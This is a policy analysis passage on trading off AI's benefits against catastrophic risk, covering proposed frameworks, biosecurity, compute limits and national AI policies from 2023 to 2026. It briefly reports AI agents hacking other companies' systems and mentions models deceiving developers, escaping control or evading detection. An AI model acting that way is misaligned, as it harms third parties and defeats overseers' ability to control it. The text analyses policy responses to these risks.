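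How much the US should fear losing a race to AGI depends on what the winner would gain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage over the loser, and that racing makes nuclear conflict more likely and safety research less effective. It concludes that cooperation would serve the US and China better than racing, since an agreement could also stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This is a good reason for the US to seek an agreement, but not to slow down on its own and hope that China follows.

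An agreement to slow development would be difficult to reach. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with weapons that countries have controlled by treaty, and judges conditions for AI to be worse on most of eight dimensions. These judgments are qualitative, so they can't establish that an agreement is impossible. Gan also describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms find it harder to pace themselves when they can hide their capabilities.

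According to Gan, inspectors could detect large amounts of compute and tell whether a company was training models or serving customers. They would find it harder to distinguish safety research from capability research, because the line between them is blurred. An agreement to stop all AI research would therefore be easier to check than one that allowed safety research to continue, but continuing safety research is the main reason to pause.

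## Which policies serve both aims, and where do they conflict?

Slowing frontier AI would delay its benefits, and rival countries might not do the same, so many people have looked for ways to make AI safer without giving much up. Some policies manage this, such as an early warning system for epidemics, which would save lives in ordinary years and also help against an engineered virus. Serving both aims is harder when good and bad uses depend on the same model or chips.

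### Testing models like aircraft

In June 2026, Amodei proposed both faster approval for drugs and other downstream applications of AI and strict rules for frontier AI. He modelled the rules on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new airliner's design before it can carry passengers.

Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would work in four steps:

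1. The company tests its models for the four dangers on Amodei's list, from biological weapons to automated AI research.
2. At least every six months, it publishes a report on the risk that remains after its safeguards.
3. An independent evaluator examines the full report and the company's most capable models, then publishes its own assessment.
4. If either assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe, or the evaluation was inadequate, a government agency can seek fines or a ban on new releases. In extreme cases it can restrict models already in use.

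Anthropic also suggests possible limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for each penalty or barring it from acting on its own view of the risk. These limits would make it harder for officials to punish a company for its politics, but could also leave the agency unable to act on a danger the evaluators missed.

Amodei wants lighter rules for drugs partly because AI may make them safer and more predictable than regulators now assume. Another reason is that a bad drug harms only the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas a virus designed with AI could spread to people who never used the model.

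Brian Williamson, writing for the think tank CEPA, would do almost the opposite, regulating particular harmful uses and leaving the general technology alone. He notes that governments regulated rail safety rather than steam power itself, and that those rules remained useful when trains switched to diesel and electricity. This approach makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, because a regulator can find whoever operates it. But a terrorist designing a virus won't follow rules on use, so the regulator has to deal with the companies that supply the model and the DNA.

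The comparison with aviation slightly overstates how good AI testing is. Nobody can measure a model's chance of escaping control the way engineers can measure how much load a wing will bear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* makes a similar point about a plan OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's. Most of what that plan needs, including ways to measure danger and institutions to do the measuring, doesn't exist yet. Anthropic itself admits that no mature system of independent evaluators exists.

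Aviation also shows what can happen when evaluators aren't independent. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators to companies at random in high-stakes cases, so that companies can't choose the most lenient.

Critics can fairly say that this division between models and applications suits Anthropic's business. The company sells AI to scientists, so faster drug approval would make its product more valuable. A company its size could easily afford the testing, and the proposed penalties restrict releasing and using models, but not how fast the company trains new ones. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

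However, the size thresholds would spare start-ups, which usually suffer most from expensive regulation. Anthropic would also face fines that rise with its worldwide revenue, and following the rules wouldn't protect it from lawsuits. The half of the plan meant to speed up AI's benefits also has support outside the AI companies. *Developing an AI Action Plan*, from FAI, another US think tank, calls for deregulating health care, energy and manufacturing so that the physical economy can keep up with software.

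### Building the defences first

Amodei's plan separates AI models from what people make with them. Policy can also separate protective technologies from dangerous ones, an older idea that Bostrom called differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that governments can rarely stop a technology with large commercial potential but can influence which technologies arrive first. In biology, this means speeding up vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying weapons for as long as possible. The order matters because a technology is very hard to contain once many people have it.

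Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea into advice for governments and research funders. They later renamed it in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), and they describe three kinds of technology worth speeding up:

- Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal plant.
- Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing the dangerous technology, as a vaccine does.
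- Substitutes do the same job with less danger, as solar panels do.

Solar power is the best evidence that this can work. Its price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total panels shipped, according to Sandberg in *Differential Technology Development*. Governments that supported it early helped make it a serious competitor to fossil fuels.

Sandberg, who worked on the 2022 paper, adds that a protective technology may need only one willing funder, whereas a ban can fail if one country or company ignores it. New funding for defences also meets less resistance than limits on research, unless the money comes out of that research's budget.

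It is hard to know in advance whether a technology is protective, and much harder for the next frontier AI model than for a virus detector. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on radar reflections because they saw no military use for it. American engineers used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks the approach is least reliable for general-purpose technologies, and AI is about as general as a technology can be. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, since it could help with other dangers.

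Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) adds the condition that the defences shouldn't depend on the right people being in charge. He imagines a city facing a new virus in 2042. Residents update their pocket air testers to detect it, clinics plan to make a vaccine from open instructions, and air filters have already slowed its spread. The outbreak ends without a lockdown order because about 60% of people follow their testers' prompts to wear masks or stay at home.

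### Defences that are useful every year

The best defences against a catastrophe bring benefits even if it never happens. For example, a vaccine platform is a standard method that manufacturers can adapt to a new disease by changing only one part of the vaccine. It can produce better flu vaccines in ordinary years, as well as a vaccine against an engineered virus if one spreads. Testing and authorising a vaccine can now take much longer than designing it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and authorisation took about 11 months. Anthropic therefore recommends agreeing on trial procedures and stockpiling ingredients before an outbreak.

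Pathogen detection can help in the same way. A broad system reads all the genetic material in a sewage sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody thought to look for. In ordinary years it can show health officials where flu or polio is spreading. If infections double every week, an alarm four weeks earlier lets officials respond when there are one-sixteenth as many cases. The alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the system doesn't treat anyone who is already ill.

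AI that finds and repairs software flaws can prevent both everyday theft and an attack on a power grid. The order of work matters a lot, because attackers can use a flaw until somebody fixes it. If AI models found 1,000 serious flaws a month and engineers could repair only 100, the backlog would grow by 900 a month, and attackers with a similar model could find many of the same flaws. So Anthropic wants governments to pay for handling 10 to 100 times as many reports as today, each in under a week. It would also send engineers to water companies and rural hospitals, which often struggle to install existing fixes.

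Restricting an AI model that can find software flaws keeps it from some attackers but also from many defenders. According to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, praised OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.5 widely while Anthropic restricted Mythos, a model of similar ability. He said GPT-5.5 might be the first such model "that defenders actually get to use". Giving defenders access is a good argument for wide release once the most important software has been repaired, but a weaker one before then.

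One objection to d/acc that Buterin takes especially seriously is that if AGI is only three years away, there won't be time to build all these defences, so governments will also have to slow down the dangerous work. His first answer is legal liability. He would even consider making the owners of equipment pay if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe. That would give every power company a reason to improve its security, but it would be rather harsh on a small hospital that couldn't afford to.

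### Safer AI without a slowdown

Castro thinks governments can make AI safer without slowing it down. In *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, September 2026), he argues that more capable models can be safer because they may be better at following rules, recognising dangerous actions and detecting attacks, and because they give researchers better tools for testing safeguards. He supports serious investment in security, testing and monitoring. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (ITIF, 2025), he preferred audits of high-risk systems to a ban.

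Castro was responding partly to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. Castro argues that no data supports such a number. He says extinction would require a long chain of events in which AI becomes far more capable, acquires goals that conflict with ours, gains enough freedom and resources, escapes detection, and overcomes every remaining obstacle.

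He is right about the data, but a long chain doesn't make the probability negligible. If each of those five steps had a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 8%.

Castro's plan works well as long as the tests go well. If a test shows that a new model would help someone build a biological weapon, and nobody knows how to fix the problem, the company has to delay the release or accept the danger. More testing can help the company recognize that choice sooner, but it can't remove the choice.

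In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a report from the British think tank IPPR, Powell and Jung (2026) object to the choice for a different reason. They say European governments switch between growing the AI industry and restraining its dangers without deciding what AI should be for. They call their alternative "directionism". In an earlier IPPR analysis, 85% of AI applications were aimed at general improvements to office processes, and only 15% at specific problems in particular sectors. Health firms concentrated on clinical tools and did much less work on preventing disease.

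Powell and Jung want governments to steer the industry by changing what it gets paid for. A health service could pay companies for reducing hospital admissions rather than for software licences. Governments could place engineers in schools and hospitals to find out what staff need. They could also create markets by law, as Britain did when it required carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles. Requiring independent audits of high-risk AI, for example, would create customers for companies that make testing tools.

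This is a better plan for spreading benefits than simply counting investment, but it would be hard for officials to choose good goals and notice when suppliers were gaming them. A hospital paid to reduce admissions, for example, might turn away people who needed a bed. Directionism also does little to address catastrophic risk. Powell and Jung call safety work essential, but most of their proposals would change who benefits from AI, not whether a frontier model was dangerous.

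### Does safety make people use AI more?

Powell and Jung also argue that safety rules can speed up adoption, because hospitals and newsrooms hold back when they don't know who will be liable for mistakes. If that is true, much of the supposed tradeoff disappears.

Medical devices provide decent evidence that clear rules can speed up approval, but less evidence that strict ones do. The economist Ariel Stern found in 2017 that the first device of a new kind took 34% longer to get through US approval than the next one. The novelty of the technology made little difference, but approval was considerably faster once the regulator had published clear guidelines.

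Strict rules can also reduce innovation. The economist Sam Peltzman showed in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after a 1962 law required American drug companies to prove that their drugs worked. Some of the missing drugs were probably useless, and other causes may have contributed, but extra trust from patients didn't offset the decline. Strict rules don't always create trust, either. The European Union requires approval and labelling for genetically modified food, yet European farmers grow hardly any and many shoppers still avoid it.

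People often use AI without trusting it. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. When the US Census Bureau asked businesses why they didn't plan to use AI, the most common reason was that it didn't apply to their work, which a safety certificate wouldn't change.

A government test also builds trust only if people trust the government and can see the results. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Big Think, 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do the right thing most of the time, down from 73% in 1958. The White House hasn't published its framework for testing frontier AI, and only the companies taking part know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, says the administration regularly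 prevents model releases on criteria it hasn't specified. Tests like these might make AI safer, but they give a hospital no reason to trust it more.

The trust argument is stronger when it concerns accidents. The meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but it damaged public support for nuclear power, and American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades. Orders had already been falling because of high costs, so the accident wasn't the only cause. Still, a serious AI disaster could delay useful applications for much longer than testing would. Safety work that prevented such a disaster would protect adoption, even if it attracted no new customers.

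### When medicine and weapons need the same model

Biology has some of the hardest conflicts. As Anthropic says, the capabilities that speed up drug discovery can also make it cheaper to develop dangerous viruses. For example, some gene therapies use harmless viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, and researchers want versions that the immune system won't attack. A model good at designing those versions might also help someone make a harmful virus harder for the immune system to stop.

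Software that predicts toxicity has the same problem. Drug companies need it to replace some animal tests. But in 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed the goal of their own drug-design software, so that it looked for poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including a known nerve agent. The researchers didn't make any of them, and making them would have been much harder than designing them.

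Companies can restrict who uses such a model, but this hinders some research. Suppose 100,000 scientists and ten would-be attackers want access. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers and 1% of the scientists would stop nine attackers and 1,000 scientists. Checking people's identities and employers would reduce mistakes, though scientists in poor countries or outside universities might find it hardest to prove who they are.

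Acting at a later stage interferes less with research. Most people who want to turn a genetic design into a real virus need to buy DNA, and the companies that make it can check both the order and the customer. These checks leave nearly all research unaffected. Sandberg warns that comparing orders with a list of known pathogens won't be enough, and Anthropic wants the screening requirement to also cover machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

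### Models that nobody can recall

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. A hospital can use the model without sending patients' records out of the building, and a small firm can adapt it without asking permission. Powell and Jung cite an estimate that adopting open-source AI could be worth £40 billion to Britain over a decade. They also see it as a way to reduce the power of a few large companies.

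The same freedom lets users remove the safeguards. If the developer later discovers that the model is dangerous, it can't take back the copies. Anthropic's proposed agency could order a company to restrict a model that runs on the company's own servers, but the order wouldn't affect weights that people had already downloaded to their own computers.

There is a good case for testing open models before release, because a developer can end an unnecessary delay but can't take back a model once it is released. Suppose a new open model would be worth £1 billion a year more to users than the existing ones. Waiting three months for tests would cost £250 million. If there were one chance in 1,000 that the tests would prevent £1 trillion of damage, the expected benefit of waiting would be £1 billion. But if an equally dangerous model were already available for download, the wait would cost just as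 much and achieve almost nothing.

Rules based on the size of a model or its developer may miss some of these cases. Buterin defended a 2024 California bill that applied only to models costing over $100 million to train. He later judged its focus on training costs fragile, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model close to the best available for about $6 million. Anthropic's size thresholds have a similar weakness, and the company accepts that a capability test may eventually have to replace the limit on training computation.

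### Chips can do only one job at a time

An hour of chip time can go to a hospital, a safety experiment or the next frontier model, but not to all three. A policy that moves compute to one of these uses therefore always takes it from another, although the loss may be small if the compute comes from capability research.

Buterin's emergency plan shows how sharply the two aims can conflict. If liability weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. This power would burden developers little unless governments used it, and he thinks urgent preparation during that time could achieve a great deal.

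Cutting the world's AI compute by 90% would hurt nearly everyone who relies on AI. Customers may use about 27% of Anthropic's compute. If that share held worldwide, the cut would leave customers with only about a third of the compute they use now, even if every remaining chip served them. The approvals would also apply to all the chips or none, so governments couldn't exempt the ones that hospitals use. A limit on training new models would protect existing users much better, but inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. The plan also fits oddly with d/acc, because it gives three institutions control over most of the world's AI.

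### How to sort a policy

Some policies barely slow innovation. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well if they need to. The paper's proposals include reporting by frontier companies, protection for whistleblowers, and secure ways for governments to share information about dangerous capabilities.

A policy is a joint gain if it reduces risk and people get AI's benefits at least as soon as they would have without it. Three questions help to identify one:

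1. What would the money, staff or chips do otherwise? A virus detector is less of a bargain if its engineers would have been building vaccines.
2. Does the policy restrict something that good uses also need? Checking DNA orders affects few scientists, while closing a biology model affects many.
3. What happens if the news is bad? Testing costs little until a model fails, and then somebody has to give up either the release or the safety.

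| Policy | Effect on benefits | Effect on risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pathogen detection | Catches ordinary outbreaks sooner | Catches engineered ones sooner | Joint gain |
| AI that repairs software | Prevents theft and breakdowns | Leaves attackers fewer openings | Joint gain if repairs keep up |
| Clear standards for medical AI | Hospitals may adopt it sooner | Prevents accidents, but few catastrophes | Joint gain, mostly on everyday harms |
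| Whistleblower protection | Hardly any | Exposes hidden dangers | Nearly free |
| Checking DNA orders | Delays a few researchers | Makes weapons harder to build | Small tradeoff |
| Power to block frontier models | Delays models that fail | Keeps dangerous models off the market | Tradeoff when a model fails |
| Restricting biology models | Some scientists lose access | Some attackers lose access | Real tradeoff |
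| Publishing frontier weights | Cheap, private use | Nobody can recall the model | Real tradeoff |
| Cutting the world's compute by 90% | Most users lose service | Gives people time to prepare | Severe tradeoff |

Where the two aims conflict, the earlier comparison between delay and extinction gives a rough way to weigh them. For people alive today, delaying every cure by a month is about as bad as a 0.06 percentage point increase in extinction risk. Holding back one model for a month would delay only some cures, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify it.

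## How have governments weighed benefits against risks?

Governments don't publish how much delay they would accept for a safer AI model, so their priorities have to be inferred from what they sign, fund and require companies to do. These often suggest different priorities. From 2023 to 2025, governments' statements shifted from AI's dangers towards its opportunities. Yet official optimism was near its height when the European Union's rules for frontier models took effect in August 2025 and California enacted its frontier AI law the following month.

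### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. A 2023 code of conduct from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, also asked developers to test for biological threats and invest in cybersecurity, according to Kraus (2025) in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

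By 2025 the tone was very different. Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7's June 2025 statement on AI. The main concerns in the statement are strain on power grids and people missing out on the technology. The Paris summit that February produced announcements of hundreds of billions of euros in investment, most of it private, and US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety".

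About 60 countries signed the Paris AI summit's statement, but the US and UK refused, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance objected to regulation that might stifle the technology. The British government said the statement did too little about national security and was too vague about global governance.

India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and made access to AI its main theme. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the US, UK and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It promotes the spread of AI to poorer countries through voluntary measures, such as shared tools and a charter on wider access.

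None of these texts is binding, so budgets are better evidence of governments' priorities. In 2024 India's cabinet approved 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) for a national AI programme. Computing power got 44% of the money, while "safe and trusted AI" got about 0.2%, or $2.5 million. India has since set up a safety institute, but it put benefits first in both its budget and its summit.

### Why the emphasis changed

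Kraus proposes four main causes: the Trump administration's influence, competition between countries, lobbying by the AI industry, and growing evidence that AI is useful and profitable.

American pressure can't explain everything, because France changed its position before Donald Trump returned to office. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, was warning that the Act "could kill Mistral". The timing fits lobbying and the hope of a national champion much better than American pressure.

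The word "safety" also became partisan. Some Republicans treat "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing policies on subjects like misinformation, so a government that wants good relations with Trump has a reason to avoid the phrase even if it continues the work. Britain, Canada and Japan all had institutes testing AI models when the G7 issued its statement. Counting how often governments mention safety therefore exaggerates how much their policies changed.

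Evidence of harm has helped put AI's risks back on the agenda, after evidence of its usefulness helped push them off. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* links Congress's new interest in AI to such attacks.

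### The United States puts speed first

President Biden's policy focused on governing AI's risks. The Trump administration has concentrated on winning a race with China and removing rules that might slow American companies, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. When Trump launched the AI Action Plan in July 2025, he promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", CIO Dive reported.

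The plan contains more than 90 actions. To speed up AI's benefits, it recommends cutting regulation, training workers and building data centres faster. To address risks, it calls for officials to test frontier models for threats to national security, support research on how AI models work, and require federally funded laboratories to buy DNA from companies that screen their customers. But officials can't spend money on the plan that Congress hasn't provided, and most of its actions place no duties on AI developers.

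The administration pushed harder to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the idea. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, but states kept passing them.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order about frontier models' ability to break into computers, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary review:

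1. Security agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences before everyone else gets it.

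The order includes measures for both aims. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence, which would be useful even if no model escaped human control. Its treatment of risk is narrow, though. A model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses wouldn't qualify for review. The order also provides no new money, and directs officials to look for existing grants that could pay for better detection of software flaws.

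Worries about competitiveness shaped the final order. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order could hold American companies back, and it cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final text also says that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

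The government seems to be stricter in practice than its order requires. ARI has complained of blocked releases, and Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the US has something close to a licensing system without a law behind it, and companies can't plan for it because nobody has published the criteria.

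### What Trump said and did in autumn 2026

On September 14, Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he signed an accord with AI executives, who promised to work with independent auditors and try to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems. He told reporters the accord was "almost like a constitution", though it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing event, Trump also backed rapid expansion of data centres.

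In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (Trump has told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports. They discussed no new laws or rules, but they agreed to commission a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, which is a much broader scope than that of the June order.

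Trump's statements kept changing. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

The task force continued its work regardless, and in early December it announced deadlines for the six companies that had signed the accord (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

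These deadlines are more specific than anything in the accord, but they are still voluntary and mostly cover preparatory steps. There is no deadline for completing the audits, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and hold its board review in January, before the auditor had examined any models.

### Three bills in Congress

The three main bills before Congress would replace promises with law. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ in who does the testing and how much a company must do before releasing a model. The effects on benefits in this table are inferences from the bills' main provisions:

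| Bill | What it would do about risks | Likely effect on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations evaluate models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Little delay unless the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, and every advanced model needs approval before release | Each new model waits for approval |
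| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet federal standards | Delays could affect development as well as release |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally, because a model could do damage inside the company that built it. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and let the regulator require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight power would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

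The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. That sequence is sensible, but an official who has to decide in the first month whether to stop a model won't have the evaluators' evidence.

Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. He also wrote that AI holds great opportunity for science, but none of the main provisions in the three bills would speed up that science. The provisions would help people get AI's benefits sooner only if safer models won more trust or prevented an accident that would have set the whole industry back.

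Some proposals are even stricter. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

The clearest change during 2026 was in how bills in Congress treated state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, aimed to set uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version and the two other bills would all leave stronger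 state laws in place. Keeping those laws is good for safety if Congress passes a weak law, but companies would have to follow several sets of rules.

Obernolte, the Republican co-leader of the FRONTIER Act, is also no longer formally on the revised bill, although Trahan is still talking to him. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, who released an outline with two Democrats in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

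Passing any of them will be hard. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would force through their own bill after the election (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Democrats take control of Congress in January. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

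### The states write the binding rules

Until Congress acts, the main American duties on frontier developers come from three states:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It also requires published frameworks, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.
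- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws delay AI's benefits very little, because none requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. California's law even includes a plan for a public computing cluster, though the plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

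These laws also offer fairly weak protection. New York fines a company at most $1 million for a first violation, which is what Anthropic spends on compute in about 13 minutes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California and New York mostly require a report only after actual harm, although they also require one when a model deceives its developers to evade control. Regulators can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident, so a law that let companies keep most near misses quiet would deprive regulators of some of the best evidence.

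Much will depend on how officials carry out these laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

### Britain pays for tests it can't require

Britain appears to have shifted sharply from AI safety towards growth in a timeline by Powell and Jung. All five British entries from April 2023 to July 2024 concern safety, beginning with a £100 million taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Of the six entries for 2025, four are measures to promote AI's growth. The other two are the government's renaming of the institute and its decision to delay or drop its AI bill.

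The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 was the turning point. Its 50 recommendations included special zones for data centres and a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030, and a £2 billion plan for computing followed that July. But Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the action plan, had also helped organise the Bletchley summit, and he recommended continuing to expand the institute. The October 2026 package, with £120 million more for the institute, suggests the government took this advice.

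Britain has been much less willing to compel companies. In July 2024 the government proposed legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but no such law has followed. The institute therefore relies on companies' cooperation. When Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026, the government had no legal power to require it. More money would let the institute test models more thoroughly, but only those that companies agree to submit.

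### Europe delays one set of duties and keeps another

The European Union has stronger legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine general-purpose AI developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

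The Act also sets separate duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of these from August 2026 to December 2027, because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. It left the main duties for frontier models unchanged. People who feel that Europe has abandoned AI regulation are therefore reacting mostly to changes in the rules on ordinary harms. The proposal resembles Brundage's triage, in which governments accept some lesser harms and concentrate on catastrophes, though the Commission presented it as a way to simplify the rules.

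The division was less clear in other changes. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, and it expanded its programmes to promote the technology. Through InvestAI, announced at the Paris summit, it aims to attract €200 billion in investment. It also put about €1 billion towards getting industries and public services to use AI, under the Apply AI Strategy. Most of the €200 billion is money the Commission hopes companies will invest, so it is a poor measure of what Europe's governments have given up for AI's benefits.

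### China promotes AI and controls what it says in public

China has the most ambitious adoption targets. Its "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. A state-backed fund created in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) to invest in AI. China could meet these adoption targets without users benefiting much, just as American students could try an AI tutor once without learning much.

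China also adopted binding rules early. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

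These controls mostly protect the government and the social order. The first category in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", and the standard barely covers biological weapons or loss of control. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. China's rules might therefore delay a chatbot's release because of its political answers but do little to stop a laboratory from building a dangerous model in private. Chinese officials have published broader guidance on severe risks, but it is voluntary.

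### Comparing words, money and duties

| | Money for benefits | Money for risks | Binding duties | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly private, with help from faster permits | Up to $10 million for CAISI in 2024 | Mainly state laws | Voluntary deadlines for auditors, December 2026 |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for computing power, 2025 | £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, 2026 | None specifically for frontier models | Growth and security package, October 2026 |
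| European Union | €200 billion target, mostly private | Mainly staff to enforce the AI Act | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports | Fines for frontier developers possible from August 2026 |
| China | 60 billion yuan state-backed fund | No published total | Tests and registration for many public services | Cybersecurity law extended to AI, January 2026 |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years | About $2.5 million of that | Labels on AI-generated media | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |

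The two columns on money are only roughly comparable. Computing power that Britain buys for growth can also run safety experiments, and the sums cover different periods. Budgets also understate the safety efforts of governments that rely on rules, because companies pay for the tests that the rules require. Europe may well get more safety testing from a few hundred officials who can impose fines than from giving the same officials a large research grant.

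### Countries that mostly use other people's AI

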